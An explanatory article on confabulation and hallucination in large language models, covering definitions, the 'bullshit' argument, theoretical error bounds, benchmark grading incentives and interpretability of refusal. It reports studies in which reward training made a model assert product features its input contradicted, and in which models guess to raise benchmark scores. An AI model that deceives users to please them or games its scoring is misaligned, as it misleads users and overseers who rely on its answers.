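# Confabulation, confident error and borrowed ideas in large language models

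## What confabulation is, and how it differs from lying and bullshit

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on them. In this field, confabulation means stating something false or groundless as if it were known fact, without intent to deceive. Newspapers and many researchers use the broader word "hallucination" for these errors and several others. Both words come from medicine. Some philosophers reject both and prefer "bullshit", in the technical sense defined by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Each name suggests a different cause for the errors, and so a different remedy.

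An invented citation is a good test case. A user asked ChatGPT about "Harold Coward's idea of dynamic canonicity". Coward is a real scholar of religion, but the user had made up the idea to bait ChatGPT. ChatGPT replied that Coward had written a book titled *Dynamic Canonicity: A Model for Biblical and Theological Interpretation*, which argued that religious principles are constantly changing. No such book exists, but when pressed, ChatGPT continued to say that it was real.

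Similar inventions have reached courts and governments. A US lawyer prepared a brief with ChatGPT and found that most of the cases it cited did not exist. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for an A$440,000 report that cited non-existent academic sources and included a fake quotation from a court judgment.

### How a model writes a sentence

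An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers train it to do this on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the internet, in a stage called pre-training. After each round of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model would give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

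To write, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Engineers call the picking step sampling. It usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Suppose the model gives two candidate tokens the scores 2 and 1. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. The higher-scoring token comes up about 88% of the time at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2. A number called the random seed starts the series of random choices, so runs with different seeds can give different answers to the same question.

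In the Coward exchange, the prompt contained a scholar's name and a phrase that sounds like a theory. Texts that contain both often go on to name a book, and academic books often have a title followed by a colon and an explanatory subtitle. A model can produce a well-formed citation by adding one likely token after another, without checking a library catalogue.

Developers then turn the pre-trained model into an assistant through further training, known as post-training. They train it on sample conversations and commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare or rate the model's replies, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of reply they prefer more likely. This can make false statements rarer if the raters notice them and mark them down, but it can also reward replies that merely please the raters.

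Neither stage of training gives the model a built-in link from a sentence to its source. Each parameter reflects adjustments from a vast number of documents, and an ordinary model keeps no record of which document contributed what. The model generates its references, and any reasons it gives for its answers, in the same way as the rest of its text. Many products now add a search tool, which places retrieved documents in the model's input. The model can then cite a page that exists, but it still generates its description of the page token by token and can misreport what the page says.

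### A word from neurology

In neurology, confabulation is a memory error in which a patient reports events that never happened, or distorts or misdates real ones, and believes the report. It is generally a symptom of brain damage or dementia. Typical causes include an aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery and Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder associated with thiamine deficiency and heavy drinking. The patient's account is usually coherent and draws on memories of actual experiences. Confabulation differs from lying because the patient is sincere and has no hidden motive. Patients tend to remain confident even when shown contrary evidence.

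Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulation, which occurs in response to a question or memory test, from spontaneous confabulation, which arises without a cue. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome are prone to provoked confabulation when the appropriate answer would be "I don't know".

The Coward exchange fits much of this pattern. The answer came in response to a question, included a real name, was coherent, and persisted after a challenge. The analogy is weaker for memory, because the patient has lost reliable access to part of a real past, while a model that outputs the title of a non-existent book has no lost memory of that book.

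Two definitions extend the word "confabulation" to language models, and they differ in scope. In the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the word to erroneous or false content that a system generates and confidently presents. This includes output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts what the system generated earlier in the same context. NIST regards confabulation as a natural result of how these systems are designed, because a system that approximates the statistical distribution of its training data will produce some accurate statements and some inaccurate ones. It also warns that confabulated citations and reasoning can make a user trust a wrong answer more.

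Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use the word much more narrowly in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They call an answer a confabulation only if it is both wrong and arbitrary (it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed). In their example, a model is asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. With identical instructions, it sometimes names the correct target, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D.

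They exclude three other sources of error from confabulation: falsehoods learned from bad training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. They do so because these errors, though they may look alike to a user, have different mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not work for another. In a blog post accompanying the paper, OATML (2024), the Oxford research group behind it, observed that the term "hallucination" had expanded to include almost every kind of error.

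If a model's training text contains the popular myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, the model might repeat it on every run. That answer is confabulation under NIST's definition but not under the one in *Nature*. The table applies both definitions to this and other cases.

| Error | NIST | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An invented book whose title changes from run to run | Included | Included |
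| A common misconception, repeated on every run | Included | Left out, because it is stable |
| A summary that contradicts the document supplied | Included | Included only if the error is arbitrary |
| A confident falsehood produced in pursuit of a reward | Included, since the definition does not mention motive | Left out, because the mechanism differs |
| The same faulty reasoning on every run, ending in a wrong answer | Included | Left out, because the failure is systematic |
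| A reply that ignores part of the prompt but contains no falsehood | Included | Left out, because nothing in it is wrong as a claim |

The narrow definition leaves out errors that a model makes consistently. The semantic entropy method of Farquhar and colleagues cannot detect these errors, because it checks whether repeated answers differ in meaning. Farquhar acknowledged this limitation in a University of Oxford news release (2024) and added that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is confident and systematically wrong.

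It can also be hard to tell which class an error belongs to. Coward's imaginary book already counts as a confabulation under NIST's definition. To apply the *Nature* definition, somebody would have to ask the question again in fresh conversations and see whether other titles came up. ChatGPT stood by its title when challenged, but this does not settle the question, because its earlier reply had become part of the input for the later ones. Different models can also produce similar inventions. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports "quite similar hallucinations" from ChatGPT, Llama, Claude and Gemini in response to the same prompts.

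A later paper, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, describes confabulation as an answer that a model produces without enough knowledge to support it, and treats disagreement between repeated answers as the consequence. This definition is closer to the clinical idea of a filled gap. It is also harder to apply, because researchers can observe disagreement directly but have to infer what a model knows.

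### The argument that model output is bullshit

On the traditional philosophical account, to lie is to say something one believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it. A liar therefore has to keep track of the truth. Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes a speaker who does not. For example, a student who has not done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable may say something true or false without much caring which. In a passage that the linguistics blog Language Log quotes in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that such a speaker need not intend to deceive anyone about the facts, but necessarily misrepresents what he is trying to do.

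Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply this idea to language models. They first resolve an ambiguity in Frankfurt, who sometimes requires deception about the speaker's purpose and sometimes only a lack of concern for truth. They call the version with deception "hard" bullshit and the version without it "soft" bullshit. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, explains that the difference comes down to intentions or the lack of them. Their argument for soft bullshit runs as follows:

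1. An utterance is bullshit if whoever or whatever produces it is indifferent to its truth.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, then it does not intend to convey truths, and so it is indifferent to truth.
4. If it has intentions, they follow from its design, which aims at convincing, human-like text. True sentences may be likelier continuations than false ones, but that makes accuracy a by-product, as it is for a skilled human bullshitter.
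5. Either way ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its output, and the output is at least soft bullshit.

The case for hard bullshit needs a further premise, which the three philosophers present as more controversial: a function that developers instil by training counts as an intention. If so, ChatGPT, whose function is to imitate a human speaker, is trying to pass for an ordinary participant in a conversation, and in that sense it misleads people about what it is doing. Anyone who denies that software can have intentions can reject this argument and still accept the one for soft bullshit.

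The conclusion applies to true output as well as false. When ChatGPT names a real book, it uses the same process that produced Coward's imaginary one. On this view, false output is not an occasional breakdown in a generally honest procedure.

The third premise is weak. A rock also lacks intentions, as Hicks and colleagues concede, and nobody calls a rock a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like claims about the world. But a pocket calculator that displays "4" after someone enters 2 + 2 also has no intention to convey a truth, and its display can serve as a claim about a sum. "Bullshit" would still be a poor description of that display, because the calculator reliably produces the right answer. The argument therefore cannot rest on the absence of a motive alone, because it also matters whether the output depends on what is true.

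That question also bears on the fourth premise, and it is partly empirical. Developers try to train models for truthfulness. Farquhar and colleagues judge these efforts only partially successful, but even partial success means that human-like text is not the only target. There is also evidence that a model's internal workings carry information about whether its answers are right. As a comparison for their own method, Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model's answer was correct from its final hidden state, the array of numbers it computes just before producing output. In a second comparison, they gave the model its own answer along with alternatives it had produced, and recorded the probability it assigned to the word "True".

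They scored both using AUROC, a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Over 30 combinations of tasks and models, the hidden-state classifier averaged 0.687 and the "True" probability averaged 0.698, so both did modestly better than chance. The classifier did worse on kinds of question it had not been trained on, which suggests that it had partly learned patterns specific to particular question sets.

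A language model could have an internal signal of truth and still be bullshitting. Frankfurt's student may know which of his sentences are doubtful and say them anyway. The signal counts against the charge of bullshit only if it influences the model's output.

### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this into a measurement. For each of a set of statements, they record two things. One is the model's "internal belief" p, a number between 0 and 1. They obtain it by posing the matter as a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability that the model assigns to the first token of the answer. The other is the model's explicit claim y, which is 1 if it presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. Their Bullshit Index is

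BI = 1 − |r|, with r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false. The spread (standard deviation) of the beliefs is σ, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation between belief and claim, r, is an ordinary correlation.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the last two false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that the first and last are true and the middle two false, r is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs. If it claims that the first two are false and the last two true, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. This last pattern is systematic lying, which, as Frankfurt held, requires attention to the truth. A low index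 is also compatible with false statements that follow mistaken beliefs, which Liang and colleagues treat as honest mistakes.

Their main experiment measured the effect of RLHF, using 1,200 scenarios from a simulated shop in which an assistant helps a user who can see only prices. The user wants a certain feature. In different versions of each scenario, the assistant has information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that the product lacks it, or no information either way. Another language model classified the assistant's claims. The table gives the share of replies in which a small model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the feature was present, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

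| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The "no information" row is close to confabulation, because the model fills a gap with a confident claim. The "feature absent" row is closer to lying, because the contrary fact was in the model's input. RLHF sharply increased both. The association between the assistant's information and its claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues infer that the model had lost its commitment to reporting the truth more than it had become confused about it. Meanwhile, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

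These figures are evidence against the simplest version of the bullshit argument, that indifference to truth follows from next-word prediction alone. The model's claims depended considerably on the information it had before RLHF, and much less afterwards. Measured this way, indifference to truth comes in degrees, and a developer can raise or lower it by choosing what to reward.

How far the result extends is less certain. The RLHF models were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, both small and old, and the shop setting makes overselling easy because the user cannot check the product. Liang and colleagues also counted four rhetorical faults: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and "paltering", which means misleading people with literally true statements. These became more frequent by 27 to 58 percentage points in the shop, but only by about 8 to 10 points on a broader set of 2,400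 assistant scenarios and about 4 to 10 points on political questions. Human raters also agreed little about what counts as one of these faults, so the counts are weaker evidence than the product claims, which one can compare with a known fact.

The index relies on the assumption that a multiple-choice probability fairly measures what a model "believes", which people who doubt that machines have beliefs will not accept. Also, if a model claims that every statement is true, μ₀ has no value, so the index can't be calculated.

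### Which word to use

Every term in use is open to objection. "Hallucination" suggests faulty perception, and a language model does not perceive. It also suggests an abnormal episode, although the model produces true and false sentences by the same ordinary process. Hicks and colleagues worry that people who think a model misperceives its sources will try to fix it by connecting it to better ones, which it may also misreport. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* objects that the word does not identify a distinct operation in the machine, because a human applies it afterwards by judging the output true or false. In the word's favour, Farquhar and colleagues note that its wide adoption reflects a real and important phenomenon.

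Unlike "hallucination", "confabulation" does not refer to perception, but it is still a term from human psychology. NIST prefers it and records complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to machines, though a similar complaint could be made about "confabulation". Hicks and colleagues think that "confabulation" also wrongly implies something exceptional, as if the model normally reported what it remembers and only occasionally filled a gap. Their objection is fair as a description of the mechanism, since true and false answers come from the same kind of computation. It is less persuasive as a description of the result, because users still need a name for answers that have no basis.

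"Bullshit" has become a common term in academic writing. *The Polite Liar* (2025) traces its use in the journal *AI & Society*, where one article calls ChatGPT a "bullshit generator". As Hicks and colleagues use the term, it applies to every sentence a model writes, so it cannot distinguish Coward's imaginary book from his real ones. In *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, a contributor to Springer Nature Communities argues that the label fits some systems better than others. In his comparison, ChatGPT usually clarified or admitted its errors, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, often repeated them. That was an informal test with one set of prompts, and because post-training can encourage apologies, they are weak evidence of any concern for truth.

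From here on, "confabulation" means a false or groundless statement that a model produces without intent to deceive and presents as if it were known. This includes both stable misconceptions and answers that change with the random seed, which I call "arbitrary" where the difference matters. A lucky guess also counts as groundless, such as a correct drug target that the next run would have replaced with a wrong one. The definition excludes the shop assistant's claim that a product has a feature when that claim contradicts its input, because ignorance does not explain the claim, whether or not it counts as a lie. "Hallucination" is the broader term for any output that is false or that its source does not support.

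### False, shallow and borrowed answers

A fluent answer can also be true and still be flawed. Fluency is only how smoothly a text reads, and a fluent text can have any of three separate faults.

An answer may be false, like the one about Coward's book. Or it may be shallow, meaning the words are right but the system cannot apply, defend or extend them. Suppose a model correctly defines a prime number as a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, but when asked for examples, it includes 51, which is 3 × 17. A reader who saw only the definition would have no reason to doubt that the model could use it.

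An answer may also be borrowed, meaning that it uses someone else's idea without credit. Suppose a user asks for a way to test the accuracy of summaries, and the model proposes a distinctive procedure that a researcher devised and published, but doesn't name her. The answer is still borrowed even if the procedure works and the model can adapt it to new cases and answer objections to it.

These faults need different checks. A library catalogue is enough to show that Coward's book does not exist, but exposing the shallow definition takes a new problem. To establish borrowing, someone has to find the researcher's earlier work and show that the idea in the answer came from it.

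## Why a model guesses instead of saying it does not know

ChatGPT could have told the user that it knew of no "dynamic canonicity" in Harold Coward's work. Researchers call this abstention, and it requires no special mechanism, because a model can produce "I don't know" the same way it produces any other text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models so often guess instead. Pre-training produces a model that makes false statements even if every document in its training data is true. Developers then judge their models largely by exams on which "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing never lowers a model's score and may raise it.

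Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, which is close to confabulation as defined above.

### From writing to judging

The mathematical part of the paper links writing a text to the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid. Every plausible text of some kind, such as a sentence that gives a person's birthday, is either valid or an error. Kalai and colleagues assume ideal training data that contain only valid texts. They then define a test called Is-It-Valid, where the task is to label each item as valid or an error. Half of the items come from the same source as the training data, and half are errors drawn at random, each equally likely.

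Any base model (one that has had pre-training only) can take this test. For each item, one looks up the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the item gets the label "valid", and otherwise it gets the label "error". The paper proves that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of test items it labels wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

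The proof treats the two kinds of test failure separately. If the model accepts a false text, it must give that text a probability above the threshold, 1/|E|. The test presents the same text with only half that probability, so wrongly accepted errors appear at least twice as often in the model's writing as in the test. The valid texts that the model rejects have some total probability in the training distribution, and a calibrated model must assign about the same total to texts below the threshold. Each valid text there gets at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the total goes to errors.

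Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up half the test. So err_iiv is 1/2, δ is 0, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

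Now suppose that the training text always gives a date and a second model always writes "I don't know". This model makes no errors. Its only output is a text that the training distribution never contains, so δ is now 1 and the inequality still holds. By the theorem, then, a model must either make errors or be miscalibrated.

Pre-training tends to produce errors. Its objective is to give high probability to real text, and Kalai and colleagues show that the calibration error δ equals the rate at which the training loss changes as the probabilities of all above-threshold texts are scaled together. When δ is well above zero, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, which is the kind of adjustment that training makes. The same holds for any program that closely fits the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it writes one token at a time.

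The inequality also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", it cannot use the opening "She lost it" or "He lost it" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it will choose the wrong pronoun at least half the time if both openings are equally common. Letter counting is a modern example. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, partly because it receives the word as a few tokens and not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one.

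### Facts that appear once

A base model errs more often when valid statements are harder to tell from false ones. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns. But a model cannot infer the birthday of someone its training data never mention, since there is no pattern to learn. For such "arbitrary facts", Kalai and colleagues derive a bound on the error rate from the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples.

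Suppose a model has ten training examples about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different local councillor's. Two of the ten examples are singletons, meaning they give a birthday that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%, even though the councillors are half of the people.

The rate matters because of an estimator that Alan Turing devised. In a random sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something not yet seen. If 20% of birthday statements in a large training set are singletons, then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people the training data do not cover. A calibrated base model imitates text that states dates, so it states a date for these people too, and it is almost always wrong. It should therefore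 get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The exact theorem has correction terms. With probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays 2/|E| is about 0.5%. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the bound is about 18% minus δ. With one million examples it falls to about 8% minus δ, so the round figure of 20% belongs to very large training sets.

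A model's errors need not be about the people who appear only once in its training data. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every birthday in the data, including those that appear once, and still errs at close to the singleton rate, because all its mistakes concern people who are missing from the data. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often they appear in the training text. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors than the bound suggests.

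This part of the theory began with Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They considered models that write without any prompt, and their example was a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. Countless sentences like it are plausible, few are true, and no rule separates them. Their bound holds with 99% probability if all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true:

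hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The 2025 paper added prompts, "I don't know" answers and the link to classification.

The singleton rate explains wrong birthdays far better than it explains invented references such as Coward's imaginary book. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes, so few publications are singletons. Kalai and Vempala conclude that their theory gives no statistical reason for a model to make up references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model's parameters have to store much else besides titles.

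The bound has not worked well as a formula for predicting error rates. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tried to use it as an equation with fixed coefficients for singletons and miscalibration. The coefficients varied considerably across types of model, model sizes and data sets, so Miao and Kearns relied only on the qualitative relationship. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and that Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption about probabilities to remove this dependence.

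### Exams that give nothing for "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle correct these errors, since it no longer aims only to imitate text, and it does reduce some of them, such as common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives because of how models are scored. Most benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models) award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model, like a student taking an exam with those rules, can only gain by guessing.

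Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right by luck, and scores 70, with no penalty for its 30 wrong answers. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer.

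The team checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may get a lower rating than a passable answer containing falsehoods. The team thinks a separate hallucination test does not solve the problem if a model that does well on it scores lower on all the others.

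Human raters may also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the reward models used in RLHF learn annotators' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. A search tool helps when the search succeeds, but when the search fails, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess.

The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. It argues that errors from pre-training are unavoidable only for facts without repeated support in the data, such as one-off details, and not for recurring regularities such as grammar.

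### Charging for errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to make wrong answers cost something and to state the cost in the question. The instructions would name a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a test-taker who wants the highest score should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

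At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 paper lists it as 2 in its examples, which does not fit its own formula. A guess with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, compared with +0.5 under ordinary grading. The table shows the expected score for answering at several levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | Ordinary grading (t = 0) | t = 0.5, error costs 1 | t = 0.75, error costs 3 | t = 0.9, error costs 9 |
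|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 50% | +0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Indian entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and hallucination researchers had already studied such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add two recommendations. The first is to state the confidence threshold above which a model should answer. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make the model, and no single model can be best for every purpose. The second is to add penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. An auditor could also compare a model's accuracy and errors at different stated thresholds to check whether it answers only when it should, without asking it to report its confidence as a percentage.

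### A refusal pathway inside a model

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of the OpenAI paper, disputes the assumption that a model can do anything other than answer. It argues that a transformer, the kind of network behind current LLMs, must always produce a next token and has no mechanism for withholding output. On this view, a model never chooses whether to answer, so rewards cannot change that choice.

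A language model has no built-in mechanism that stops it from answering when it does not know, but it can learn to admit ignorance, because an admission is also a sequence of next tokens. It needs to do this on the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and studies of models' internal workings suggest that it can partly learn to.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism behind this guessing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They studied features, patterns of internal activity that researchers can often match to a concept, such as a person or a sport. To trace how features influence one another, they built a replacement for part of the network that was easier to interpret. They then tested their hypotheses on the original model by strengthening or weakening groups of features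 and observing what it wrote.

Without chat formatting, Haiku continued the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A sentence that starts like this usually ends with the name of a sport, so the guess is reasonable as a prediction of text. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

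The tracing suggested that a group of "can't answer" features produces the apology. Features that respond to chat prompts in general activate this group, so the model refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the activation. When the question is about a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress the group, and the model answers. The table lists the main interventions.

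| Question | Usual reply | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Raise the "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Lower the "known answer" features | Sometimes a word that suggests doubt, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Raise the "unknown name" features | Not enough to cause a refusal |
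| A paper by Josh Batson, one of the team | Apology | Raise the "known answer" features | A confabulated answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | A famous paper that he did not write | Lower the "known answer" features substantially | Eventually a refusal |

The Karpathy question is the most informative because Haiku got it wrong without any interference. Several of the features active for Jordan were also active here, though more weakly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the refusal even though it lacked the answer. Once it began to answer, it produced a plausible title from his field. Coward's name may have had the same effect on ChatGPT, since he is a real scholar, but nobody has traced how it produced that answer.

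The failed intervention in the third row suggests that this is not the whole mechanism. The team also had to change features far more strongly than those features vary in ordinary use, and inferred that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many simpler components, and found components that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. Strengthening such components could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew. The components also disrupted the part of the network that normally carries facts about a named entity to the position in the text where the answer begins.

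Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the base model, yet the components affected refusals in the chat model. They infer that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, a base model can detect that a name is unfamiliar and still complete the sentence with a guess, because pre-training does not teach it to use that information to decline. Post-training can teach it to do so, but the signal is rough, because a model can recognise a name without having learned a given fact about the person or thing it refers to.

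### Whether hallucination is inevitable

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied a paper by Kalai and colleagues, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The paper gives the example of a program that holds a fixed list of questions with their correct answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would never state a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues offer it as a counterexample to claims such as *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, the title of a 2024 *Scientific American* article. A model still could not answer every question correctly, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

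The proofs are limited in scope. The singleton bound in the 2023 paper applies to calibrated models and weakens as miscalibration grows. Kalai and Vempala expressly reject the reading that hallucination is inevitable, and note that post-training already reduces its rate while making models somewhat less calibrated. They use "calibration" to mean how closely a model's output matches the distribution of its training text. A system that declines obscure questions departs from that distribution, but its stated confidence may still be entirely accurate.

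A second kind of proof comes from the theory of computation. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues (2024) define hallucination as any mismatch between a computable model and a computable function that gives the true answers, and prove that no LLM can avoid mismatches on all inputs. Under this definition, declining to answer also counts as a mismatch wherever the true function gives an answer, so the theorem does not show that a model must state falsehoods. It also does not show how often mismatches occur on questions that people ask. If they occur only on rare inputs, they would matter little to users.

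Kalai and colleagues also describe work on a trade-off between accuracy and breadth. For many classes of language, a model that generalises beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The program with a fixed list is an extreme case of the second outcome, and almost nobody would want it as an assistant. The practical question is how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid a given number of false ones.

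### What the incentive argument leaves untested

The mathematics shows that guessing raises a score, but not how much of the guessing in today's models results from that. A model may give a false answer because it cannot retrieve the fact, or because training has taught it not to abstain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them by experiment. The paper compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind, but the honest reply differs, so any change in its behaviour is easier to attribute to incentives. The paper describes its study as complementing the theory, not correcting it.

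In the simulated shop described earlier, training for user satisfaction made unsupported product claims far more common, which is experimental evidence that rewards matter. But that experiment rewarded pleasing a customer rather than scoring well on a benchmark. The 2025 paper includes no experiment that trains the same model under both grading rules and counts the false answers.

The theory also simplifies answers by sorting them into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", although a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user means. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, the same as one with twenty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits but defend the three categories as an improvement on grading answers only as correct or incorrect.

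### Training a model to abstain

Several groups have now used the penalty in reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error. A model that maximised this reward would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ), which is the threshold t written in terms of λ, but trained models do not reliably learn to do this.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, using grade-school mathematics problems. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34, per wrong answer. Separate runs used penalties below and above that value.

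| Penalty for an error | Accuracy at which answering pays | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of break-even) | 37% | Abstains on 1% or 3% of new problems, depending on the seed |
| 1.87 (0.8 times break-even) | 65% | Abstains on 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times break-even) | 75% | Still answers 94% |
| 9.4 (4 times break-even) | 90% | Abstains on 99% or more |

None of these runs produced a model that answered the easy problems and declined the hard ones. At a penalty of 1.25 times break-even, the model kept answering because training improved its mathematics, and its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps. At the highest penalty, its accuracy on the problems it answered reached 77% to 80%, short of the required 90%, and it stopped answering. It then abstained even on problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts, which it could have answered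 at almost no risk. The experiment used one small model and one type of problem, where right and wrong are unusually clear.

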